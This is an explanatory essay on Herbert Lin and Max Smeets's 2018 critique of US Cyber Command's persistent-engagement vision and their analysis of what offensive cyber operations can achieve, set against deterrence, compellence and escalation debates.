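# Herbert Lin and Max Smeets on US Cyber Command's 2018 vision and the purposes of offensive cyber operations

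## What did US Cyber Command announce in 2018, and why did Lin and Smeets examine it?

United States Cyber Command is the part of the American military that defends the Pentagon's computer networks and conducts operations in the networks of other countries. In March 2018 it published *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, a twelve-page "command vision" announcing that it would contest foreign hackers continuously, and as close as possible to where they work, instead of waiting to respond to a serious attack. This policy broke with about seven years of declared restraint. It is usually called "persistent engagement", although the document uses the term "continuous engagement" instead.

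Herbert Lin and Max Smeets, both then at Stanford University, examined the vision within weeks. Lin had published on how conflicts in cyberspace might grow and end as early as 2012. Smeets was working on whether hacking gives states anything of strategic worth, a question he answered with a conditional yes in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (2018). They wrote four texts together that year:

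- *What Is Absent From the U.S. Cyber Command 'Vision'*, an essay of May 3 on the website Lawfare, about gaps in the document.
- *Offensive Cyber Capabilities*, a paper for CyCon, a conference on cyber conflict that met in Tallinn from May 29 to June 1, about what states can gain from such capabilities.
- *An outcome-based analysis of US cyber strategy of persistence and defense forward*, a second Lawfare essay, of November 28, about where the policy might lead.
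- "A Strategic Assessment of the U.S. Cyber Command Vision", the fourth chapter of *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018), a book that Lin edited with Amy Zegart for the Brookings Institution.

### Why spying and attacking look alike

In the introduction to that book, Lin and Zegart (2018) define an offensive cyber operation as the use of cyber capabilities, for national security purposes, to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an adversary's information or systems. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads or copies information without authorization, integrity when someone alters data or programs, and availability when a system no longer works for its owner. An operation that only takes information is a cyber exploitation, such as the theft of millions of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which Lin and Zegart attribute to China. An operation that degrades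 integrity or availability is a cyberattack, such as the 2012 Iranian operation that destroyed 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

The victim of an intrusion can seldom make this distinction in time. Spies and attackers usually get in by the same techniques, so an administrator who discovers an intruder learns very little about what the access is for. Attackers also tend to prepare a target long beforehand, for instance by installing a back door through which they can later deliver a destructive program. They have to spy on the target too. A torpedo with a large enough warhead will damage any ship, wooden or steel, but a small change in a computer's configuration can make a cyber weapon useless against it, so the attacker needs detailed intelligence that is current up to the moment of use.

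This matters because it can lead to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, within cyberspace or beyond it. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, trace the modern idea to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who had deliberate escalation in mind. Later writers added accidental escalation, such as when a weapon hits the wrong target, and inadvertent escalation, when one side does something it considers harmless but the other sees as a provocation. An ambiguous intrusion could easily cause inadvertent escalation. Lin and Zegart describe the gravest case, in which a state that finds a foreign intruder in its nuclear command systems during a crisis may conclude that a strike on its nuclear forces is coming, when the intruder only wanted to learn the state's intentions.

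### The policy of restraint

Before 2018, American policy relied on norms (shared expectations about what states may do) and deterrence. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. According to the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), it works through the adversary's estimate of costs and benefits. It therefore depends on whether the adversary believes the threat.

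Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), in *Persistent Engagement*, traces this policy through official documents. In its 2011 strategy for cyberspace, the Obama White House gave the military a small role and promised to exhaust other options, whenever it could, before using force. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said the Pentagon would maintain "an approach of restraint" to any cyber operations outside US government networks. In its 2015 strategy, the department still mainly told its forces to be prepared. By then Iran had targeted American banks and Navy networks, Russia had penetrated American military networks, and North Korea had hacked and blackmailed the film company Sony. Meanwhile, the Pentagon built up 133 cyber teams but kept them largely in reserve.

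Even when US policy favored restraint, the country carried out some offensive cyber operations. Lin and Zegart begin their survey of American interest in cyber offense with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. They then cite a deputy defense secretary's 2016 statement that the country was dropping "cyber bombs" on the Islamic State. Newspapers also reported a campaign to sabotage North Korean missile tests. But such operations were exceptions. PPD-20, a secret directive issued by President Obama, required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences.

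### What the command proposed

The 2018 vision starts from the threshold of armed conflict, the level of harm above which international law would traditionally treat an action as armed conflict. US Cyber Command wrote that adversaries constantly operate against the United States below that threshold. They know how much the United States will tolerate before it responds, and they use that knowledge to steal intellectual property and personal data, weaken democratic institutions and gain economic, diplomatic and military advantage without fear of legal or military consequences. On this account, the harm is cumulative, so no single intrusion has to be serious. Harknett (2018), in *United States Cyber Command's New Vision*, put this recognition first among the document's merits. Officials had been classifying hacks as either nuisance crime or possible surprise attacks on infrastructure, and a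 sustained campaign to erode a country's power fits neither category.

The command's answer was superiority, which it defined, following joint military doctrine, as enough dominance for a force to operate securely "at a given time and place" without prohibitive interference. The command also held that in cyberspace all targets change, capabilities eventually stop working and no advantage is permanent. On this view, forces must keep winning superiority, which is why the command tied it to persistence.

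The command expected continuous action to produce superiority in three ways. Resilience would leave adversaries fewer weak points. Operating close to the origin of hostile activity would reveal what adversaries intended and stop some attacks early. Continuous engagement would impose what the command called tactical friction. For example, if a foreign intelligence service learns that someone has been inside the servers it uses to launch intrusions, it has to replace the servers, work out which of its tools are still secret, and assign skilled people to guard its own networks instead of breaking into others. The command expected adversaries to shift resources to defense and attack less. Most of the remaining attacks would be inconsequential, American forces could concentrate on the dangerous ones, and adversaries would eventually stop believing that hostile activity was worthwhile. Harknett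 stressed that the friction itself produces this effect, whereas deterrence would rely on a threat of punishment.

The early steps in this chain are almost mechanical, but the later ones are much less certain because they are predictions about governments. The command gave no evidence that a government whose hackers run into trouble would move people from offense to defense rather than hire more of both. It proposed to judge success by the options open to decision makers and by the reduction of adversary aggression, but left the metrics for later.

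The command acknowledged two risks in its vision. Concentrating on highly capable states and violent extremists would leave fewer people for other threats, and adversaries would accuse the United States of militarizing cyberspace. It made "no apologies" on the second point because it believed its adversaries had already militarized cyberspace. The command did not list escalation as a risk. Lin and Smeets discussed this omission in their May essay, and even Fischerkeller and Harknett, who defend the policy, called it notable.

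The command's previous vision, *Beyond the Build* (2015), had a different tone. It described the command's mission as assuring the Defense Department's networks, deterring or defeating strategic threats, and supporting commanders of joint forces. The command had to be able to conduct offensive operations, but in appropriate circumstances and on orders from top leaders. It wanted other agencies to trust that it would act with restraint, and it called for transparent and accountable procedures for approving operations. In the 2018 vision, by contrast, the command wrote that lengthy approval procedures cede freedom of action, and it mentioned deterrence only twice, briefly.

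The 2018 vision departed less from the command's 2015 position than this contrast suggests. Harknett listed the presence of peer competitors among the assumptions that were new, or newly explicit, in 2018. But in 2015 the command had already acknowledged that the nation "is facing peer competitors in this domain". It had also told its commanders to think of themselves as always in real or imminent contact with adversaries, and had asked for cyber options for peacetime as well as war. The premises were largely in place by 2015, though the command concluded from them then that it must be ready, and only in 2018 that it must act.

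### The argument from constant contact

Much of the reasoning behind that conclusion came from Harknett, of the University of Cincinnati, and Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, which they published in May 2017, set out that reasoning and already recommended "persistent engagement" by name. Schneider points out that Harknett was scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command when they wrote it. The match between their theory and the command's account of its own experience therefore supports each less than it would if the two had arisen independently.

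They argue that restraint makes sense on land, where sovereignty divides the world into segments and a state that stays inside its own can usually expect to avoid contact with its rivals. Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, argued that cyberspace has no such segments. Networks interconnect, so rivals are in constant contact whether they want it or not. Equipment and data change all the time, so openings keep appearing, and what lies behind them is valuable. A state that holds back in these conditions leaves the openings to others and loses ground over the years, without making cyberspace any quieter.

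Deterrence has two weaknesses in cyberspace. Its success is measured by the absence of action, as Harknett said in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), but cyberspace is an environment of constant action. It also requires a known culprit, and capable hackers can hide who they are. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) called continuous action an imperative and "not a choice". They still favored deterrence for armed conflict and for cyber operations equivalent to an armed attack, but wanted persistent engagement for the competition below that level.

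This is a persuasive description of how networks differ from territory, but the case for going on the offensive has a gap. Constant contact shows only that a state must be active all the time, not where it must act. A state that patches its systems every day and hunts for intruders on its own networks is persistent too. Justifying operations in foreign networks requires the further premise that defense at home cannot keep up. The command asserted this from experience, most of it secret. Schneider's chronology lends some support, since attacks on the United States multiplied under the policy of restraint, though that does not show that restraint caused the increase. She adds that the American economy and military came through those years rather well.

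### Defending forward

The Pentagon adopted the idea of working abroad in a new cyber strategy, whose summary it released on September 18, 2018. The strategy committed the Department of Defense to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. This made "defend forward", a phrase Cyber Command had used in its vision, policy for the whole department. The strategy also set priorities that the vision lacked, focusing on states that pose strategic threats, above all China and Russia. The department kept deterrence for malicious acts that amount to a use of force, much as Fischerkeller and Harknett wanted, and endorsed the voluntary norms that a United Nations expert group had drawn up.

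Schneider treats defending forward as one of the activities that persistent engagement covers. It was unclear how much defending forward permits. In its mildest form, American operators would enter a foreign network to watch hackers prepare and learn about their tools. It might also include attacking the systems that the hackers depend on, possibly before the hackers had done anything. Lin and Smeets noted in their November essay that the Pentagon had no formal definition yet. They guessed that it would resemble the older military term "counter-cyber", which covers offensive and defensive missions to disrupt or destroy an adversary's cyber capabilities, both before and after the adversary uses them. Even the mildest form begins with a break-in, and the targets, like anyone else, have trouble telling whether an intruder intends to watch or to attack.

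Cyber Command also became a full unified combatant command on May 4, 2018, equal in rank to the US military's other top commands, after years as a subordinate of US Strategic Command. Congress had ordered the change in its defense act for fiscal year 2017. Lin and Zegart thought the promotion might give the command more authority to conduct operations independently, and officials were then discussing whether to loosen the requirement for presidential approval.

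### Why outsiders had kept away

Lin and Smeets's first essay had appeared the day before Cyber Command's elevation. They accepted most of the vision's account of the problem, including that earlier strategies had been "less than successful" and that activity below the threshold of armed conflict can have strategic effects, but they doubted its proposed response. By November they described the new documents as a fundamental reorientation of strategic thinking whose side effects nobody yet understood well, and called for systematic research.

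Lin had been trying to encourage such research for some time. In March 2016 he and Zegart held an unclassified two-day workshop on the strategic use of offensive cyber operations, with academics, think-tank researchers, and current and former officials. Scholars had written far more about cyber defense than about offense, and Lin and Zegart attributed much of this to secrecy. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, recalled that in the early 2000s even the phrase "offensive cyber operations" was classified. Lin and Zegart argued that secrecy is especially harmful in a new field of conflict, because people in different organizations need to learn from one another. They contrasted this with the Cold War, when researchers outside government developed much of nuclear strategy. Bernard Brodie worked out the fundamentals of deterrence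 by threat of retaliation, Kahn added the ladder of escalation, and Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin developed theories of arms control. A few scholars had studied cyber offense without access to classified material, but most had found it easier to avoid the subject.

The full text of PPD-20 was available online after it leaked in 2013, but people with security clearances were not allowed to read it outside secure facilities. In their introduction, Lin and Zegart therefore relied on newspaper accounts of the directive and took no input from anyone who held a clearance. The 2018 vision did not pose this problem because Cyber Command had published it.

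## What can a state achieve with offensive cyber capabilities?

Cyber Command's plan assumed that a state gains something by operating in other countries' networks. In their CyCon paper, *Offensive Cyber Capabilities*, Lin and Smeets examined that assumption for states in general. They drew on a wide range of cases to ask whether such capabilities change what military power is useful for, and considered four uses of force: deterrence, compellence, defense and swaggering.

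The political scientist Robert Art distinguished the same four purposes in his 1980 article "To What Ends Military Power?". The CyCon paper's subtitle is "To What Ends?", so Lin and Smeets very probably took the scheme from him. In Art's terms, defense means using force to ward off an attack or limit the damage from one. Compellence means using threats or limited force to make an adversary do something or stop doing it. Swaggering means displaying military power for prestige, with no specific demand. It is partly a catch-all for uses the other three don't cover, though Art thought that prestige might also make a state's threats and defenses more effective.

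Art applied the scheme to nuclear weapons and concluded that they had made defense less useful, made swaggering more useful, and ruled out compellence by actual nuclear attack. Lin and Smeets reached almost the opposite conclusions about cyber capabilities. They saw value in compellence and defense, found little in deterrence, and left the question of prestige open.

### Why cyber threats deter so little

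Lin and Smeets judged cyber capabilities "not particularly effective" at deterring an adversary's military action, except when the state making the threat has a credible reputation. Harknett and Fischerkeller had raised the separate question of whether threats of any kind can deter hackers.

Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, explain why such threats are weak. A government facing a threat has to judge how much damage the other side can do and whether it would do it. The damage is fairly easy to judge for conventional weapons, because states display aircraft at air shows and test missiles in public. But threatening to hack a particular dam and open its flood gates prompts the dam's operators to repair the system or disconnect it from the internet. A vaguer threat keeps the weapon usable but gives the adversary little information with which to judge the threat.

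A state's reputation can get around this problem, because an adversary can judge the state by what it has already done. A state widely believed to have helped build Stuxnet does not have to demonstrate its next program. But reputation is a poorer guide than a missile test, because success against one system is little evidence that a state will succeed against the next.

Scholars have not become more optimistic since. In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Fischerkeller (2021) described a near-consensus that cyber operations on their own have no direct use for strategic deterrence. Easttom (2026) writes that the features of cyber operations complicate deterrence signaling and damage assessment, among other things. These two problems are connected, because an attacker that cannot tell how much harm it has done can hardly threaten a specific amount of further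 harm. Easttom adds that the technology often changes within days, while institutions often need weeks or months to decide. A state may therefore lose the technical means to carry out a threat before it has decided whether to do so.

### Striking first in defense

According to Lin and Smeets, cyber capabilities contribute to defense by giving states options for preemptive and preventive strikes. A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent, and a preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that is still growing. Art classifies force by its purpose, so both count as defense even though they may look like offense.

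In his 2018 article *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, Smeets borrowed a distinction from nuclear planning between counterforce capabilities, for use against whatever an adversary's military operations depend on, and countervalue capabilities, for use against vital assets such as electricity and water supplies. His counterforce examples include Operation Orchard, in which Israeli aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria on September 6, 2007. Israel had allegedly used a program that fed Syria's air defenses a false picture of the sky, so that aircraft without stealth technology could cross the country unnoticed.

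Smeets classed Stuxnet as countervalue. President George W. Bush had complained that his only choices were to let Iran get the bomb or go to war to stop it, and had asked for a third option. Smeets quoted the journalist David Sanger's account, in which the operation was meant both to cripple Iran's nuclear progress for a while and to convince Israel, a US ally, that there was a better solution than an airstrike.

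These successes depended on conditions that are hard to meet. In an operation like Orchard, where the aircraft rely on the program working first, its failure could be disastrous for the pilots. Smeets argued that counterforce capabilities also cost more overall, because a state that wants to respond wherever an adversary mobilizes must prepare and maintain one for each possible theater. Preemption is especially demanding because the attacker must already have access when the crisis begins.

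Even a technically successful operation may only delay a threat. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen observe that American sabotage of North Korean missile tests demonstrated capability without causing escalation, but did not halt the weapons program.

Smeets saw value in offensive cyber operations both on their own and in support of conventional forces, but he explicitly excluded what a state might gain from threats alone. The CyCon paper also covers those possible gains, and its most original claims are about influencing another government's decisions.

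### Prestige without a parade

Lin and Smeets considered the value of cyber capabilities as a "prestige weapon" unclear, because these capabilities are largely non-material and do not last. A state cannot display code in a military parade, and a program that impresses experts may be useless after a software update.

Prestige also depends on rarity. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, said that "well over 100" countries could launch cyberattacks. If that is right, merely having the ability brings a state little prestige.

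The attack on Saudi Aramco suggests that a state might improve its political standing by using an offensive cyber capability. Smeets notes that the malware contained several coding errors and that the attackers executed the operation badly. But he thinks the attack may still have improved Iran's standing, because Iran showed that it would not immediately back down after others used a kind of weapon it had hardly developed itself. This is one speculative case, and the attackers destroyed computers rather than merely displaying the means to do so.

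### Yielding in private

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. *Coercion and Cyberspace*, an analysis for Spain's Elcano Royal Institute (Gomez, 2018), quotes Thomas Schelling's definition of compellence as "a threat intended to make an adversary do something". In another passage, which NSI (2018) used in a briefing on military persuasion, Schelling describes punishment that continues until the other side acts. A government that gives in to compellence has to change course, often in public and under pressure, whereas a deterred government does nothing, and nobody can be sure that it ever meant to act.

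Lin and Smeets thought that cyber capabilities could ease this difficulty in two ways. First, the effects of a cyber operation can stay secret, while those of a bombing normally become public, so the target can back down without losing face. They expected this to de-escalate the conflict. Second, the attacker may be able to reverse the effects. A blocked website works again when the attacker stops flooding it with traffic, and the owner of encrypted files can read them again with the key, though the attacker cannot undo the destruction of a centrifuge. The target has more reason to comply if it knows that doing so will restore the old situation.

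Neuman and Poznansky had already proposed a version of this that causes no damage. The coercing state privately tells the target's leaders what it wants and reveals a zero-day vulnerability in their systems, a flaw that the defenders have not yet discovered. The target can then repair the flaw, but it has learned how skilled its opponent is and may suspect that the opponent knows of more. Because good vulnerabilities are expensive to find, giving one away also shows determination, and giving away a very damaging one shows that the issue matters. However, the target might misread the message, and repairing the flaw might disable other operations that rely on it.

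### A worked example

Suppose that state A wants its neighbor B to stop arming rebels on A's territory. A's hackers encrypt the database B's army uses to distribute fuel and spare parts. The public notices nothing. A then sends B's defense minister a private message, offering the decryption key once B stops arming the rebels.

B has to believe that the message is genuine, but databases also fail by themselves, and criminals or a third government could pose as A. A reversible effect lets A reward compliance and also prove its control, by restoring the database for an hour at a time it has announced in advance. But B can publish that proof or use it to justify retaliation. For the bargain to work, A must hide the operation from the public and reveal it to B's leaders. A state can do damage with an operation that it keeps secret from everyone, as with Stuxnet in its early stages, but it cannot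 use that operation to make a demand.

A can make the demand clear by writing it down. The demand should also be something B can do without much explanation, such as ending secret arms shipments. Neuman and Poznansky note that when the threat is private, B can justify its new policy however it likes, so even a visible concession might be possible. They do not expect large concessions. They write that the United States would not give up Hawaii to prevent a blackout, and that Taiwan would probably not surrender its sovereignty under threat of a train derailment.

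B has much less reason to trust the offer. Gomez writes that yielding can invite further demands, and that a state that compels others finds it hard to prove its assurances. A can hand over the key, but it cannot easily show that its hackers have left B's networks. A also knows that B gave in, so B's leaders save face only as long as A keeps quiet. A careful government would rebuild the database whatever A promised, and with good backups it might finish within days. A can therefore offer only the time and money that B would save by getting the system back sooner.

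Secrecy also limits how much pressure A can apply. Effects that stay hidden tend to be small, unless they fall on the government's own military or intelligence systems, as with the army's database here. No government could have hidden the power cut that hackers caused in Ukraine in December 2015, which affected more than 230,000 people. A's program might also spread through connected networks from the army's database to a hospital's, and A would then lose both secrecy and control. The mechanism Lin and Smeets describe is therefore plausible, but mainly for modest demands on governments that cannot quickly repair what they have lost.

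### Reversible pressure in a crisis

Fischerkeller accepts that reversible operations are useful in everyday competition between states. He and Harknett argued in 2019 that such operations let a dissatisfied state express itself while limiting the risk of escalation. But he thinks Lin and Smeets neglected the conditions of a military crisis, in which important interests are at stake, time is short and war is more likely.

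Fischerkeller's argument comes from Schelling, who held that the advantage in a crisis often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. A state that uses a reversible operation, and tells the opponent that it is reversible, shows that it can still back down. The opponent may conclude that it will, and may press harder. Fischerkeller thinks this is particularly likely in a confrontation over Taiwan, because China already believes the United States is in decline.

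This seems too strong as a general rule. In 1962, President Kennedy could have lifted the naval blockade of Cuba at any moment, yet it still put the Soviet Union under pressure. If pressure continues until the opponent acts, the next move is the opponent's, even if the state applying the pressure could stop. In A's case, the weakness is that B can make repairs while pretending to negotiate.

Fischerkeller's doubts about de-escalation have better support. He cites Schneider's analysis of war games held at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, whose 150 to 200 participants were government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six games, the players launched offensive cyber operations only after attacking with conventional weapons, and they repeatedly said this was because they feared escalation. The games show how Americans expected an adversary to react, and a real adversary may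 react differently. But they suggest that officials would hesitate to use cyber operations as mild pressure in a crisis.

### The record from 2000 to 2016

Valeriano and Jensen compared such theories with what states had done. Their paper for the Cato Institute covers 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, taken from a dataset they maintain. They counted campaigns rather than single intrusions, so one operation might involve thousands or even millions of incidents. They divided the operations into espionage, disruption (such as defacing websites or blocking them with traffic), and degradation (damaging or destroying part of the target's networks or their functions), which accounted for about 15 percent. They then looked for political concessions by the target and for retaliation in cyberspace within a year.

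Only 11 operations, or 4 percent, appear to have produced even a temporary concession. In all 11 cases, the attacker also used other instruments, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. Valeriano and Jensen concluded that cyber operations do not seem to produce concessions by themselves.

This is a serious challenge to Lin and Smeets, but the 4 percent is not a success rate for compellence, because many of the operations were espionage. A spy who steals aircraft designs demands no concession from the victim. A fair test would count only operations that came with a demand.

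The dataset is also least reliable on the cases that matter most here. Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that there are surely countless operations outsiders have never heard of. If Lin and Smeets are right, successful compellence is especially likely to be among them, because the target wants to keep it secret to save face and the attacker wants to keep it secret to preserve its methods. This secrecy also makes Lin and Smeets's claim very hard to refute.

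Most of the 11 operations were long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. This somewhat supports the idea behind the 2018 vision, that causing sustained trouble for foreign hackers can influence their governments. Valeriano and Jensen interpreted these operations differently, stressing that American operators had typically waited in adversaries' networks, gathered intelligence and retaliated with precision. They opposed a shift toward striking first.

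The figures on retaliation fit Lin and Smeets's argument better. Only 89 of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor. But Fischerkeller found that none of the disputes in the dataset included a military crisis, so the figures cannot show that cyber pressure would be safe in one.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a more recent test. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, cites the muted results of Russian cyber operations there as evidence against treating them as decisive or coercive weapons. It adds that states have largely failed to deter or compel others with such operations. The war is strong evidence against hacking being able to force a country to surrender, but weaker evidence about private bargains over small concessions, because Russia was demanding far more than any government would give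 up to keep its computer systems working.

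## What did the 2018 vision leave unanswered?

US Cyber Command planned to wear down other governments' hackers through continuous disruption, not to strike private bargains with those governments. In their May 2018 essay, Lin and Smeets examined how much of that plan the command had explained. They accepted its account of the problem and sorted the gaps by the usual parts of a strategy: ends (its goals), ways (its methods) and means (the tools and actions it requires).

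It seems fair to judge the vision as a strategy, since Harknett had praised it as effectively one that addresses ends, ways and means. One could still object that a military command should not settle such matters. Officials reportedly disagreed about whether operational commands should issue strategy or only carry it out, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute at George Washington University. In February 2018 the command had circulated only a single page, and Lin and Smeets conceded that even the later twelve-page version could not address everything. The command also left implementation to a separate campaign plan, which may have contained some of the missing detail.

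### An undefined advantage

US Cyber Command wrote that seizing the initiative would bring superiority, "culminating in strategic advantage over adversaries". It defined superiority and persistence, but not the advantage they were meant to produce. Lin and Smeets had to infer from Fischerkeller and Harknett's work that advantage meant a shift in the distribution of power toward the United States. They asked what the country would sacrifice for this shift, and warned that more power might not bring more security. The command named security and stability as its goal, but gave no timeframe and did not explain how one country's advantage would make cyberspace more stable.

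The vision gave no costs either. Schneider later noted that in 2018, the command's first year with its own budget authority, it executed $43 million in contracts, while Special Operations Command managed a procurement portfolio of $2 billion. She also thought the vague goal would make success hard to recognize. The command's task force on Russia, for example, might finish its work after the 2020 election, after the 2022 election or never. Its success might mean that nobody tampered with election data, that Russia had less influence on social media, or that Americans trusted their elections. Each of these would call for different operations.

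Lin and Smeets noted that the vision never uses the word "escalation". They allowed that earlier policymakers may have given fear of escalation too much weight, but did not think it sensible to ignore the risk. Jason Healey of Columbia University had made a similar criticism in The Cipher Brief. He approved of the command's diagnosis and its new way of operating, but thought it had overlooked the possibility that years of operations in other countries' networks, some of them friendly, might fail and make dangerous mistakes more likely.

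Lin and Smeets accepted that the main problem in cyberspace was "death by a thousand cuts", but they also worried that a command focused on small intrusions might be unready for a rare, severe cyberattack, perhaps during a conventional war. Something similar had happened after September 11, 2001, when the US military concentrated on terrorism and let its ability to fight a near-equal adversary decline.

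The vision partly answers this, since one of the command's five imperatives was to create advantages for military operations in all domains, including in wartime. The command wrote much less about protecting the country from a severe attack. In September 2018 the Department of Defense gave both tasks more weight. It put the ability to fight and win wars first, and committed to preempting, defeating or deterring attacks on critical infrastructure that could cause a significant incident.

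Even so, the worry has persisted. In *More Aggressive and Less Ambitious* (2020), Rovner, a former scholar-in-residence at the command, found that it still emphasized peacetime competition. He noted that the United States had never fought a conventional war against an enemy with sophisticated cyber capabilities. In September 2026, in *The Cyber Gap*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argued that the country lacks the defenses and the credible deterrent to counter Chinese hacking, which China developed partly to cause havoc during a conflict. The severe threat remains after eight years of daily disruption, though this does not show that the disruption distracted anyone from it.

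### Can persistent engagement do without deterrence?

Lin and Smeets understood why the command wanted to move on from cyber deterrence after years of muddled debate. But they thought that leaving deterrence out of the vision implied it was irrelevant, when the country still needed it against unlikely but severe attacks.

US Cyber Command's 2018 vision discussed deterrence but did not explain which acts would bring punishment or what the punishment might be. The command promised to contribute to national strategic deterrence and listed deterring aggression among the results of persistent action. It also wanted adversaries to "hesitate to confront the United States", which describes deterrence without using the word.

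There is little disagreement about severe attacks, because Fischerkeller and Harknett also kept deterrence for those and called the two approaches complementary. The dispute is about everything below the threshold of armed conflict.

In March 2018, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argued against relying on deterrence. In *Why the U.S. Should Switch from Cyber-Deterrence to Playing Cyber-Offense* (Sulmeyer, 2018), he called the Cold War a poor model because both superpowers were then vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, whereas the United States now has more to lose from hacking than its less connected adversaries. Threats are also easy to misread, as when Soviet leaders took NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer for a prelude to war. And if no attack comes, nobody can be sure that a threat prevented it.

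This last objection also applies to disruption. The command's leaders wrote that they had disrupted a concerted effort to undermine the 2018 midterm elections. But as Rovner observed, outsiders don't know what foreign governments had planned or how hard they tried.

James Miller, a former undersecretary of defense for policy, and Neal Pollard, a former intelligence officer, wanted a more active American policy as well as deterrence. Miller and Pollard (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, called such a policy overdue but rejected the idea that deterrence does not work below the threshold of armed conflict. The United States can respond to hacking with sanctions, criminal indictments or, in extreme cases, military strikes, and adversaries will take those responses into account. It can also make its systems resilient enough that an attack gains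 little. They argued that if American strategists set such tools aside because they believe deterrence fails, that belief becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

They also found an inconsistency in their opponents' case. Fischerkeller and Harknett had written that a state with a sustained advantage in cyberspace should restrain itself, because the losing side might otherwise escalate. But a state that holds back because it fears escalation is being deterred, so deterrence must be possible below the threshold after all.

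That seems right, but it does not show that American threats would work against the activities that trouble Washington most. Miller and Pollard themselves noted that Chinese hackers kept stealing intellectual property for years after President Xi Jinping had agreed to stop. They propose stronger deterrence in the hope that larger and better coordinated penalties would succeed where smaller ones had failed.

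The command moved toward Sulmeyer's position. He became senior adviser to its commander, General Paul Nakasone, and in 2020 they published an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Rovner noticed that the word "deterrence" never appears in it. Nakasone and Sulmeyer wanted to make adversaries less effective, whether or not they changed their minds, and Rovner thought this more realistic. The White House has not given up on deterrence, though. It released a national cyber strategy in March 2026, and the law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) that the strategy signals a more aggressive deterrence posture.

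### Defense at home

Lin and Smeets thought the command had said too little about resilience, the ability of systems to withstand attacks and recover from them. They wrote that its only words about how to increase resilience were a promise to share intelligence and operational leads with other agencies. The complaint is right in substance, because the command did not explain how it would make the Pentagon's own systems more resilient. But it is slightly unfair, because the command listed the sharing as a separate measure.

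Lin and Smeets also wanted the command to acknowledge that better defense makes offense safer. Suppose American operators wipe the servers of a foreign intelligence service, and the service considers attacking an American electricity company in return. If the company can restore power within an hour, the service gains little from retaliating, and the United States can act with less fear of it. Harknett had praised the vision for linking resilience, defense and offense, and the command did write of moving "seamlessly between defense and offense". But the command was only describing how its forces would operate, and did not mention that better defense leaves an adversary less to gain by retaliating.

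Even a fuller explanation would have been of limited practical use, because private companies own most American infrastructure. Harknett acknowledged that the command had not explained how to align their efforts with its own. Sulmeyer, though enthusiastic about offense, wanted the government to work with large technology companies to make stronger security the default for ordinary users, who could still opt out. The Department of Defense promised to help strengthen critical infrastructure, but described its primary role in defending the homeland as stopping threats before they arrive. Defenders of persistent engagement have not dismissed resilience either. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) called the Biden administration's focus on defense necessary but insufficient.

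Foreign hackers can also operate inside the United States, for example by renting an American server. US Cyber Command noted that threats cross borders and expressed a "scrupulous regard for civil liberties and privacy". American guarantees of those liberties depend on citizenship or presence on US soil, so Lin and Smeets asked how the command would engage a foreign adversary operating inside the country. The vision contains no answer. Its remark about privacy appears in a list of things the command would explain to overseers and the public, and sets no rule for operations.

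The promise to give leads to law enforcement does suggest a division of labor, and the agencies worked in roughly that way during the 2018 elections. Rovner recounts that the command and the National Security Agency gave information to the Department of Homeland Security for protecting election systems and to the FBI for countering foreign trolls on social media. This arrangement covers problems the command can hand over, but leaves open what happens when an operation abroad leads the command's own people to a computer in the United States.

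### Two ways to box

The command was least explicit about the means it would use. Lin and Smeets compared persistent engagement with Muhammad Ali's boxing. Ali could dodge punches until his opponent tired. A command that worked like this would mainly deny hackers their targets and let them waste their effort. But Ali could also punch so often that his opponent had no chance to attack, and sometimes knocked him out. Both styles are persistent, so a commitment to persistence does not show how much the United States will attack.

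The vision's text fits either style. US Cyber Command mentioned "fast, temporary, and reversible sanctions", discreet messages to adversaries, and pursuing attackers "across networks and systems", but did not explain what its operators would do when they caught up with them. Harknett insisted that taking the initiative meant staying a step ahead of adversaries, not going on the offensive.

Lin and Smeets turned to Sulmeyer for a more concrete idea of the means. Sulmeyer, whose slogan was "target capabilities, not calculations", proposed measures of very different severity. In the mildest, an official telephones a cloud company or internet provider, which then cuts off the hackers. The hackers will soon return, but while rebuilding they often make mistakes that leave them easier to watch and disrupt. If such measures were not enough and the nation's defense was at stake, American hackers could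 erase computers on a large scale, disable the accounts and passwords that adversaries use, and cut off their access to services. Because hackers often reuse their equipment, he expected this to make every part of their work harder.

Lin and Smeets agreed that the 2018 vision would cause friction, but doubted that the friction would lead to a lasting advantage. Sulmeyer had promised less. He wanted to stop adversaries from hacking the United States, however they weighed the costs and benefits.

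The boxing comparison also has limits. A knockout ends a match, but the command believed that no advantage in cyberspace is permanent. Hackers can also work through the computers of innocent owners, which has no equivalent in boxing.

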